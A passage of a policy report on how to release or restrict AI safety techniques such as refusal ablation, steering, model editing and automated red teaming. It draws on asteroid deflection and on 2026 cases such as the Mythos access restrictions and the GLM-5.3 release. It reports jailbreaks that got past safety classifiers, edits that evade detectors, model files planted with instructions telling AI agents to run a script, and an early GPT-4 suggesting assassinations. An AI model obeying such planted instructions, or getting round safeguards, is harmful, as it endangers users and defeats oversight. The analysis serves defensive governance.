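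Vision of Earth, a research group concerned with asteroid manipulation, proposes going further in stages. States would first share all their data on asteroid paths, then give the UN the details of every mission that interacts with an asteroid. New rules would then ban anyone from putting an asteroid more than 20 metres across on a path that meets Earth, or from bringing one closer than a high lunar orbit. An inspection body would monitor compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material into weapons. The final stage would be enforcement that no state could veto.

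The rules about paths are the most practical part, because observatories in many countries could check them without anyone's permission. They would also reduce the risk of accidents from mining asteroids close to Earth. The first rule would need an exception for defence, since an asteroid heading for Earth stays on a collision path until someone has pushed it far enough. Enforcement without a veto is much less likely, because some of the countries able to deflect asteroids hold a veto now.

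### How deflection compares with the AI techniques

The sources on planetary defence cited above don't compare it with activation steering, refusal ablation, model editing or automated red teaming. The comparison below is therefore original to this report, and its account of the AI techniques relies on the experiments described earlier.

| | Asteroid deflection | Activation steering | Refusal ablation | Model editing | Automated red teaming |
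|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | A few states | Anyone running an open-weight model, and customers of steering services | Anyone running an open-weight model | Anyone who has a model's parameters | Anyone who can query a model |
| Cost | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a mission | Little beyond running the model | One graphics processor, or nothing for a ready-made model | Little beyond running the model | $58 to over $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests |
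| Visibility of use | High | None on a private copy | Uploads are visible, private use isn't | Very low, even to the model's users | Visible to the company if the model is hosted |
| Ease of copying | Very hard | Easy, though a vector normally fits one model | Very easy | Very easy once someone shares the file | Very easy for a list of attacks |
| Precision needed | High to hit Earth, low to miss it | Moderate, since too much strength garbles the text | Low | High for a single fact | Low, since one success in many attempts is enough |
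| Time to respond | Usually years | None on a private copy | None after a download | None until someone notices | Short, but enough to patch some hosted models |
| Possibility of recall | Controllers can stop a slow push, but can't undo a collision | A service can withdraw a feature, but nobody can recall a published vector | A site can delete a file, but not its copies | A company can restore a hosted model, but not downloaded copies | Nobody can recall an attack, but a patch can make it useless |

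The precision row matters most for the argument about misuse. Critics of the deflection dilemma rely heavily on the fact that hitting Earth is harder than missing it. No similar difficulty protects against refusal ablation, because removing refusals takes less precision than installing them properly. Reversing the effect of steering may take only a change of sign. Model editing demands more care, but attackers and developers need the same amount.

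### What carries over

Sagan and Ostro advised looking for dangerous asteroids before building anything to move them. An AI laboratory can do much the same by measuring how a model behaves with its safeguards removed, or running the sign-flip check on a steering method, before it decides what to release. It can also have other groups repeat the measurement, as IAWN does with its three centres. This would be especially useful for AI safety tests, which often give different results for the same model.

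Looking for dangers is riskier in AI than in asteroid detection. An asteroid catalogue could in principle help someone choose an asteroid to misuse, but only if that person could also move it. An attacker can use a list of working jailbreaks without any further equipment. Because automated red teaming both finds vulnerabilities and produces the means to exploit them, its findings and its raw outputs need separate treatment in a way that asteroid data doesn't.

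**Public tests on harmless targets.** DART's designers chose an asteroid that couldn't hurt anyone, told other agencies in advance, and let others check the result. AI researchers can do much the same. They can show that an editing method works by planting a false fact about an invented town instead of one about vaccines. They can study how refusals work by training a small model to refuse questions about gardening and then removing that refusal.

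A method tested safely on a harmless target may still be dangerous to publish. People who read about DART learned that a collision can move an asteroid, but they had no spacecraft to do it with. People who read a full description of how to remove a model's refusal to discuss gardening may be able to remove a refusal about weapons within hours. Harmless tests may also miss important things, as Hera's surprises suggest. A method that implants a false fact about a town in a model might fail with one about medicine, so a developer may still need restricted tests on dangerous subjects.

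IAWN and SMPAG had agreed on their thresholds years before asteroid 2024 YR4 was discovered, so nobody had to argue about what counted as serious while the probability of impact was rising. AI developers could also agree in advance on thresholds for a measurement such as FAR.AI's estimate of dangerous capability.

Suppose developers agreed to warn each other when a model scored above 0.5 on biology with its safeguards removed, and to commission an outside study of uplift before release when it scored above 0.7. These thresholds are invented. Llama's 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.56 after refusal ablation, would require only the warning, while the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.73, would require both. As with asteroids, the first threshold should trigger a cheap step that does no harm if the alarm is false. The steps that take longest should start earliest, even on weak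 evidence.

AI thresholds would be harder to trust than asteroid thresholds. More observations of an asteroid nearly always improve the estimate, because the asteroid doesn't evade detection and its path follows known laws. An AI model's score can jump after release if someone finds a better way to remove its safeguards. A developer might also train a model to do well on the agreed test. The thresholds would therefore need regular revision.

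**Joint decisions.** When a red team finds a weakness that affects several companies, the companies can decide together when to publish it, much as space agencies would discuss a mission. The group has to be small enough to agree and include everyone who could disrupt the plan. SMPAG roughly meets both conditions, although Byers and colleagues note that past exercises have tended to leave out Russia and China. A small group of companies that run closed models could also meet them.

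Joint decisions achieve less for techniques that thousands of people can use. If ten laboratories agreed not to publish a way to remove refusals, an eleventh group or a single hobbyist could publish it anyway. A rule requiring consensus would also let one cautious laboratory block useful defensive work without stopping anyone outside the group. Consulting widely before publishing makes more sense than giving every participant a veto.

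The liability problem also carries over. If researchers risk a lawsuit for reporting a weakness but risk nothing by keeping quiet, they will report fewer weaknesses to the people who can fix them. Protection for good-faith testing is easier to agree on before something goes wrong than after.

### What does not carry over

Most of the differences in the table arise because an open-weight model is much easier to obtain and alter than a deflection mission is to launch. A mission needs a rocket, a launch site and a large staff, and other countries can watch it leave. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model and alter it, perhaps without leaving a trace that anyone else can see. Governments can therefore plan around a short list of states with deflection technology, but nobody could compile a complete list of people able to steer or alter an open model.

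This also limits what AI governance can borrow from the nuclear rules. A ban on nuclear explosions in space can work because few states could break it and others would probably notice. Banning refusal ablation would apply to a very large number of people, most of whom nobody could observe. A ban might still discourage companies and hosting sites, which can be identified and located, but private use would continue.

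An inspection body would run into the same difficulty. Inspectors could visit a launch site or check an asteroid's path from the ground. They could also inspect a large AI company's computers and ask who has access to its trained attacker models. But they couldn't inspect every personal computer, and a steering vector is a list of numbers that someone could store almost anywhere.

The other large difference is how quickly the risk changes. The natural risk from asteroids doesn't grow while people discuss it, but models improve within months and attackers can adapt to a defence. Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait therefore doesn't suit techniques that protect models already in use.

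### Where the comparison is closest

How closely an AI technique resembles asteroid deflection depends on who controls the model. The closest match is automated red teaming with an expensive attacker model that its developer keeps private, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red. Few organisations can build one, the developer can control who uses it, and companies can patch some of the weaknesses it finds. SMPAG's practice of announcing tests and discussing plans in advance could work well among the few companies involved. The comparison would no longer hold if someone stole the attacker model or published its attacks.

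Only the developer of a closed model can steer or edit it internally, or allow a customer to steer or fine-tune it, and the developer can reverse any change for everyone. The main danger is misuse by whoever is in control, which was also Sagan and Ostro's first concern about deflection. But outsiders can't see inside a closed model the way they can track an asteroid, so checking what the developer has done would need something like the access that Vision of Earth proposes for inspectors.

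Steering and editing open-weight models have little in common with asteroid deflection, and refusal ablation has the least. A country that decided not to build a deflection system could be fairly sure that no private individual would build one instead, but a researcher who decides not to publish an ablation method has to consider how soon somebody else will.

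## Choosing who gets a technique

A researcher with a new safety technique has five main options for releasing or withholding it. Researchers can combine these options, for example by publishing their results now and their code a year later.

### Five options, from open to closed

Full publication means releasing the description, the code and any vectors or altered models. It helps people the researcher could not have listed in advance, such as a small company that steers its chatbot and doesn't know that the steering has weakened its refusals. It also lets anyone check the work. But attackers receive everything on the same day as defenders, and nobody can undo the release. Full publication fails when attackers can act faster than defenders, which is usually the case when the target is an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

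A researcher can instead publish findings without code, reporting what the technique did, to which models, and how often. This keeps the technique from people who can run a program but couldn't write one, though it also makes the results harder for other researchers to check. If the description is detailed enough, a skilled reader could still rebuild the software and share it, so the researcher may also have to leave out parts of the method.

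With a delay, defenders get the technique first and everyone else gets it on a fixed date. This protects people who can install a fix before then. But it also holds up useful research and keeps users from learning of a weakness that may already affect them. A delay achieves nothing if there is no fix to install, or if someone else publishes the same technique first.

Vetted access gives the technique only to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. It stops casual misuse while letting some defenders use the technique. But vetting takes staff and time, and small organisations often lack the credentials or contacts to get access. Vetted access also fails if a user leaks the technique. One leak is enough if the technique is a list of prompts or a steering vector, so keeping the technique on the owner's servers and letting vetted users run it there is safer.

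The most closed option is internal use only. It protects against everyone outside the organisation except people who steal the technique or discover it themselves, but it doesn't protect against misuse by the organisation itself. Defenders elsewhere get no benefit, and outsiders can't check whether the technique works.

### What happened when companies restricted models

The best recent evidence about these options comes from 2026, when several AI companies limited access to models that were unusually good at hacking. Models are easier to restrict than techniques, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but has no such control over an idea that fits in a few pages.

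Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a vetted-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview that began in April. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Without such help, many of the volunteers who maintain free software might not have been able to afford the model.

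Outsiders gained access to the model within weeks. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they managed this partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. It reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating. Checking partner organisations carefully is of little use if a contractor's staff can get access another way.

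In June Anthropic tried to serve the public and vetted defenders with the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable 5's conversations and block requests that look like harmful hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to also block many probably harmless requests from ordinary users, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the limit would still produce nothing dangerous.

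OpenAI already had a vetted-access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and by May it offered three levels. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and verified defenders got a version that refused less often. A smaller group, responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorised attacks on their own systems. Individuals using the most permissive models had to use phishing-resistant logins, which limit the damage from a stolen password.

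GPT-5.5-Cyber is the closest precedent for restricting a technique. OpenAI didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and trained it mainly to be more permissive, so OpenAI was restricting access to a model that refuses less. Refusal ablation gives anyone with an open-weight model something similar without an identity check.

How well one company's restrictions work also depends on what its competitors release. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports British government tests in which GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 runs, and Mythos in 3 of 10. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. An attacker who could get past OpenAI's safeguards therefore had little need for access to Mythos.

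### The June order and the Chinese releases

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

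The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost no additional capability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government had not given it a detailed written explanation that outsiders could compare with its account.

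Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls completely. The Commerce Secretary wrote that a licence was "no longer required", in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

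Nationality was a poor way to separate attackers from defenders. It excluded foreign security staff but not American criminals. Anthropic also couldn't apply it, so American defenders lost access too. Any rule about who may use a technique needs a test that someone can carry out.

Meanwhile, the Chinese company Z.ai was releasing an open model, GLM-5.2. On 14 June, The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) noted that Z.ai had announced the model but that nobody could yet download its parameters. According to SemiAnalysis, they appeared on Hugging Face on 16 June, four days after the US order, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the order can't have prompted its development. But the order did help Z.ai's marketing, and The Context advised businesses to consider keeping an open-weight model as a backup in case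 they lost access to their main supplier.

CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with those of an older Claude model, so it was no substitute for Mythos 5 as a hacking tool. But the order lasted 18 days, while people can keep a downloaded model indefinitely. A business that switched to a private copy would also have moved from a service that monitors for abuse to a model that nobody monitors.

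Z.ai itself chose to delay releasing the parameters of its next model, GLM-5.3, whose capability had alarmed even some supporters of open release. Axios reported that Z.ai planned to test and strengthen the safeguards in the two weeks before the release, and that it gave selected security partners special access. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, believed it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

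The two-week delay gave defenders a small head start, enough to find many flaws but rarely enough for maintainers to write patches and users to install them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the delay also didn't cover a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, whose parameters Z.ai released before those of the full model. Once the full model's parameters were public, anyone able to remove its refusals could use the sensitive features reserved for vetted partners.

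### Giving defenders an advantage on purpose

Proposals for differential access would make such decisions more systematic. The aim is to give defenders an advantage by controlling who gets a capability, how soon, and with how much help. A developer would promote low-risk capabilities widely, offer riskier ones only to vetted users, and restrict the most dangerous to a few defenders.

To choose those defenders, the developer asks how many people depend on each defender's work and whether the defender can keep the capability secure. A company that makes widely used software may do well on both counts. A small hospital is important to its patients, but it may have nobody who can use an advanced security tool or protect it from theft. The hospital would gain more if a trusted organisation ran the tool and shared the results.

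The argument for differential access is that a blanket restriction can leave defenders worse off. Attackers may steal a similar capability, build one or find it in an open-weight model, while defenders who obey the rules go without. Differential access works less well when attackers and defenders want the same capability. For example, a security team and a criminal may both want a model that doesn't refuse to write exploits. The developer then has to judge the person, who can lie about their purpose.

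In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) similarly suggested that researchers consider sharing some findings only with people who are building safeguards. They were concerned about alignment work that also speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities. For example, studying a model's internal workings could help researchers detect deception, but could also help them design more powerful models. The UK's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had expressed interest in helping researchers share findings in this way.

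Guest and colleagues warned that this would often be the wrong choice, because it conflicts with scientific openness and makes findings harder to check and build on. The warning is especially relevant to safeguards against tampering, which outside testers have often found weaker than their inventors reported. If only a small group had seen them, their weaknesses might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

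### The case that restriction concentrates power

Restricting a technique leaves it with large companies and governments, which may be able to misuse it on the largest scale. Ball and Hackemann make the strongest case for this concern, warning in their paper's full title that alignment researchers are unintentionally building "a Censor's Toolkit". They consider it misuse to use alignment to violate human rights such as freedom of expression, or to serve a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision to do so.

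They gathered cases from each stage at which a developer can control a model.

| Method | Safety use | Documented political use |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Removing unsafe or low-quality text | Chinese companies remove text that matches lists of politically sensitive keywords |
| Training a model to refuse | Declining dangerous requests | China's internet regulator reportedly requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party |
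| Changing the system prompt | Setting a model's role and limits | Grok's answers moved towards the political views of its owner, Elon Musk, apparently after changes to its instructions |
| Filtering answers | Blocking harmful text | The Chinese model Yi-large wrote an answer critical of Xi Jinping, which then disappeared and gave way to a refusal |

The Chinese rules have legal force. Since August 2023 they have required AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values", and chatbots such as DeepSeek refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Some Western models also give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese text they were trained on had passed through state censorship. Their developers may never have intended this.

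Political control can also cause accidents, as when an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" led Grok to praise Hitler and produce antisemitic answers. Ball and Hackemann also report that governments in Russia, Iran, Vietnam and elsewhere have tried to influence models, and that the Trump administration has pressured American companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion.

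The cases in the table are good evidence that people who control models will use safety methods for political ends, but none of them involved activation steering, refusal ablation or model editing. Steering and editing would still suit that purpose, because users may not realize that anything is missing from a planted account of what happened at Tiananmen, whereas they can tell when a model refuses to discuss it.

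Restricting a technique could also take away a way around censorship. Ball and Hackemann describe, but don't adopt, the view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the private networks that people use to get around internet censorship. Someone who removes the refusals from a censored open-weight model may have the same purpose. The same jailbreak can help a criminal, but a rule against refusal ablation would affect people evading censorship as well as criminals.

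Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the worry further in an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that would outperform people at virtually all intellectual work. They argue that better alignment would reduce the danger from the AGI itself but increase the danger from whoever controlled it. An AGI with goals its designers didn't intend might try to take power from humanity, because power is useful for achieving almost any goal. But if it reliably did what its designers wanted, they could use it to dominate everyone else.

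They don't think this tradeoff is unavoidable in principle. An AGI that served the interests of every being with moral standing would leave no outsiders for its controllers to exploit. But current techniques let whoever applies them choose the goals, and someone with access can apply them again later. Making a system easy to correct has the same drawback, because a feature that lets a company fix a mistake in its AGI's goals would also let a dictator replace them.

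In a small example recounted by Guest and colleagues, OpenAI first trained an early version of GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only later to decline harmful requests. Between the two stages, a tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI progress. The model suggested assassinating named leaders of the field because it was following its user's wishes closely.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that the argument about AGI is speculative, and they examined only a few techniques. Its conclusion also varies by technique. Work that makes a model's behaviour more stable under attack may reduce misuse by outsiders without giving the model's designers much new control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect several social measures to reduce both dangers, including independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm and less pressure on companies to race each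 other. Publishing a model's parameters is harder to judge because it lets more people misuse the model but leaves less power in a few hands.

### Replies to the objection

Companies and states don't need the published versions of these techniques. A company that wants to censor its own model already has the parameters and people who can retrain it, so withholding a steering vector from the public gives the company no new power. Restriction does give it more power when it keeps outsiders from discovering what the company has done. A method for detecting edits, for example, should be public even if the editing method is not.

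Ball and Hackemann want more tools of this kind, including standard tests of censorship and political bias that anyone can run on a closed model without its developer's cooperation. Existing tests tend to cover one country or a single left-right scale, so they would miss much of what an authoritarian government might want to hide. They also want developers to disclose their training methods, at least to independent auditors, and they want enough competition that users can switch to another provider. They oppose stopping alignment research, because criminals and unstable systems would still cause harm without it.

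Ball and Hackemann partly accept the objections that governments have older ways to censor AI, such as banning a foreign model outright, and that courts in democracies can stop abuse. But a court needs a law to apply and a government willing to enforce it. In the United States, the First Amendment may even protect a private company that manipulates its model's answers.

Governments can try to keep powerful AI away from malicious actors. Guest and colleagues suggest blocking their access to large computing clusters and limiting the release of the most powerful open models. These measures could work against criminals, but they are less reassuring when the malicious actor is a government, because the officials enforcing the limits would also be the ones evading them.

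Restricted access therefore needs rules for the people who grant it. They should publish the criteria for access, explain refusals, allow appeals, and set a date when the restriction ends unless they justify extending it. After the June order, Anthropic argued that a government should be able to block unsafe AI releases, but only through a transparent and fair legal process grounded in technical facts. A similar standard could reasonably apply to Anthropic's own decisions about who gets Mythos.

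Warnings about open models often come from people who sell closed ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with similar cybersecurity skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He may be right, but his company benefits if customers and regulators agree. An independent body would be a better judge than a competitor of who should have access.

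### Protecting independent testers

Much of the harm from restriction falls on independent researchers. Large companies can negotiate access to a closed model, but university groups and lone testers often can't. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that open models help researchers with few resources do safety work. They also think it's important that enough researchers stay financially independent of the large technology companies, because industry money can influence research even when nobody intends it to.

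Looking for jailbreaks in a closed model may also break the company's terms of use, so a researcher who reports one could lose their account or be sued. Under proposed safe harbours, the company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts over the research, provided they followed published rules.

Those rules could require testers to stay out of other people's data and systems, report serious flaws promptly, and keep working attacks private until an agreed date. It is better to judge testers by what they do than by where they work, because requiring them to belong to a university or a well-known company would exclude many of the people who most need protection. Criminals who claimed to be testers would lose the protection as soon as they used an attack on someone else or sold it.

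A company can make such a promise quickly but can also withdraw it, and the promise doesn't bind prosecutors. A law would be more dependable and could protect testers whose findings embarrass the company. It would need to limit how long the company can keep a finding secret, or the duty to report privately would let the company hide damaging findings.

Companies have begun to build reporting channels. Anthropic, for example, launched a programme for reporting potential jailbreaks of Fable 5 that could help hackers. It runs on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws. Such a channel is useful, but testers also need to know in advance that they won't get into trouble for using it.

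The June order made that trust harder to build. Amazon, a Glasswing partner with lawyers and a close relationship with Anthropic, had found the weakness, and the government's response took the product off the market. If reporting a minor flaw can lead to that, companies have reason to discourage testing, and testers have reason not to report what they find.

A shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks could prevent some of these overreactions. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attacker would need to do, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. But the companies writing the scale will have their own products judged by it, so independent testers and governments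 should help write it.

### Choices for the four techniques

The right option depends on the result and may differ between two discoveries about the same technique. The following examples are hypothetical, but each resembles work described earlier.

Suppose a researcher finds a better way to remove the part of a steering vector that weakens refusals. The method deserves full publication. Someone could reverse it to keep only the harmful part, but refusal ablation already lets attackers do much the same thing. The people who need the method include every business that steers an open-weight model, and nobody has a list of them. If the work also produced a vector that makes a particular model evil, the researcher could withhold that vector, since businesses that need one for preventative steering can build it themselves from a few hundred examples.

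A researcher who develops a new form of refusal ablation that needs little compute and works on the latest open-weight models should publish the findings without the code. The researcher can report which models failed, how often they still refused and how much ability they kept, but should leave out the altered models and the details that would make the method easy to rebuild. Developers of open-weight models should receive the full method so they can test their next releases against it. Delaying publication would do little to protect models people have already downloaded. In the worked example, publication did more harm than good only after somebody built an easy tool, and withholding the code and key details makes such a tool less likely. If an equally good tool is already public, withholding them would protect little, so the researcher might as well publish everything.

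If a researcher develops a model-editing method that plants a false fact without leaving the traces current detectors look for, it makes sense to delay publication so that a new detector can be built. People who download an edited model usually want to know about the edit, so a detector would help them, whereas people who download a model without refusals usually chose it for that reason. The researcher could share the method with detector builders and hosting sites, and set a publication date six months ahead. If they still have no detector by then, the researcher should publish the warning anyway and withhold only the code, because users need to know that an edited model can pass a scan.

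An attacker model trained for automated red teaming, like OpenAI's GPT-Red, suits vetted access, with its parameters kept on the owner's servers. Other developers could submit their systems for testing and receive only the attacks that worked against them. Few organisations can build such a model, and most of the companies submitting hosted systems could patch the weaknesses it finds. If the owner kept the model for internal use, those companies would have to discover the same weaknesses some other way, perhaps when criminals exploit them.

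The intrusion into Mythos Preview suggests that the owner should also check its contractors, record every use and limit how many attacks a customer can request. Until it can do these things, it should keep the model internal. Independent testers should be able to apply under the same rules as companies, so that the owner isn't the only one who decides which systems to examine.

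## What platforms and law can do after release

Nobody can take back a technique once it is public, but many people who want its results download an altered model from a hosting site or pay a company to run one. Platforms and governments can therefore act against altered models, services that sell access to them, or people who use them to cause harm.

Open-weight models are easiest to supervise when people use them through a service. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that people can run these models on their own computers or through an inference provider, a company that runs models for customers in the cloud. An inference provider can look for abuse and close accounts. For private copies, the only remaining check is the law against the harm itself. Hacking and fraud are crimes whichever model the criminal used, but the police can act only after they find out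 about them.

### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The company can remove content or suspend the uploader's account. ConductAtlas notes that another clause lets the company restrict material outside the listed categories as machine learning changes. Hugging Face's terms of service also let it remove anything at its sole discretion. It therefore has the authority to remove altered models, but deciding which ones to remove is difficult.

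The word "designed" makes the decision depend on purpose. A model that someone altered to write ransomware clearly breaks the rule, but one that has only lost its refusals may write ransomware too, and its maker can say that it answers everything and has no particular purpose. The code-hosting site GitHub faces a similar problem with AI tools for making sexual or extremist material. Under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, reviewers consider a project's context, including how its makers configure and market it. This makes it harder for makers to escape the rule by relabeling a project, but reviewers have to examine each project individually.

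Hugging Face built its policy largely around consent, as *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains. Consent is a good test for deepfakes, because the person shown either agreed or didn't, but it is little help with a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, because nobody knows yet who the victims might be.

### Uneven enforcement

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with most of its refusals removed, and an unrestricted version of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1. Users had to accept conditions before downloading the remaining GLM-5.3, but this took only a click.

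Leaving that model up is consistent with a rule about purpose, since its name didn't mention attacks. But other uploaders openly marketed models for offensive hacking, and those stayed up too. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others. Without a stated reason, uploaders can't tell whether the company objects to what a model can do or to what its page advertises, and the easiest response is to change the model's name.

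Hugging Face also handled earlier cases unevenly. It removed models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice but kept models that imitated Joe Biden's, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. In 2025 the site hosted thousands of models for making images of real people without their consent, many clearly intended for sexual content. They were still there more than a week after the press reported them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) summarises a 2026 test of nine image-editing tools on the site by the research group AI Forensics. Seven produced fake nude images without testers having to bypass any safeguards.

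Enforcement works better when the violation is beyond dispute. A reviewer can confirm that a file contains a trojan without guessing what its uploader intended. In November 2026 the security firm Malspark found five Hugging Face repositories with malicious model files. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three carried hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

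When a user reports a repository on Hugging Face, the site opens a public discussion, according to its *Moderation* page. This lets the uploader reply and others see the complaint. But a public discussion is a poor place for evidence that includes a working attack, and it may draw attention to the model before anyone removes it. A private channel for dangerous findings, with a public record of the decision afterwards, would avoid both problems.

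### Whether removal is worth it

The best argument for removal is that it affects people who depend on ready-made models. A few providers account for most downloads, so a host could make a large difference by acting on a handful of accounts. Removal can also protect people who download these models, because criminals can exploit the demand for them to spread ordinary malware. At least four of the five malicious repositories had names that advertised an uncensored or abliterated model.

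Opponents reply that the models will move to other sites. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, the image-generation site Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people, and it gave uploaders a short period before deletion. Users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media later found them (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

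This is good evidence that a motivated group can save a collection of models, particularly with advance warning. It doesn't show how many ordinary users went to the new site to get them. Civitai's notice period was fair to uploaders but gave archivists time to copy the models. A host could instead stop public downloads immediately and let uploaders retrieve only their own files while they appeal.

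A file that one host removes can also stay available on another. After Hugging Face disabled one of the files with a trojan or hidden instructions, it was still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models, where its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed the match by comparing hashes, without downloading the model. Hosts could share the hashes of files they remove, which would catch exact copies with little effort but miss altered or recompressed ones.

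A host could find more altered models by tracing how they were made. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a method that uses information from uploaders to link models and datasets in a network, showing, for example, that one model is a compressed copy of another or was trained on a particular dataset. The researchers label a few models and datasets as censored or uncensored, and software uses the links to estimate labels for the rest. A model trained on data with the refusals deliberately removed is probably uncensored too, whatever its name. An uploader can defeat this method by leaving out the model's history, so a host would have to require that information or inspect models without it more closely.

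Removal has drawbacks even when it works. Security researchers lose models they use legitimately, although a host could offer them vetted access. Researchers could also count and test altered models while these were on a public site, which they couldn't do if the models moved to private chat groups. And a company that can delete anything for any reason may do so for bad reasons. Payment processors have even less obligation to explain their decisions to the people affected.

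It makes sense for hosts to remove models whose makers market them for attacks or boast of testing them on ransomware. A host could leave models that have only lost their refusals out of search results and recommendations, keep them available by direct link, and watch whether downloads fall. In either case, it should publish its reasons. If hosts enforce a rule only against models that are labeled honestly, the main effect will be to encourage uploaders to mislabel them.

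### What the laws cover

Some legal rules apply to a technique, others to a model or a use, and this difference largely determines whether they can reach someone who alters a model at home.

| Rule | Target | Who must act | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on modified models | General-purpose models that someone has changed significantly | The modifier, above a threshold | The model |
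| EU ban on abusive sexual imagery | Systems that make child abuse images or intimate images without consent | Suppliers, and users with that purpose | The system and its use |
| UK offence proposed in 2025 | Tools for making child abuse images | Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies one | The tool, including an altered model |
| China's main generative AI rules | Services offered to the public in China | The service's operator | The service |
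| China's draft export controls | Listed AI technologies going abroad | The exporter | The technology, unless it is already public |

Only the Chinese export draft comes close to regulating a technique as such, and it exempts techniques that are already public.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for a general-purpose AI model fall on its provider, the person or organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market. If a developer uploads a model to a hosting site, the developer, not the site, is the provider. The act doesn't specify when someone who changes another developer's model becomes a provider too, so the European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines.

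The Commission considers someone who modifies a model to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale danger from the most capable models). It treats a change as likely to be significant if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

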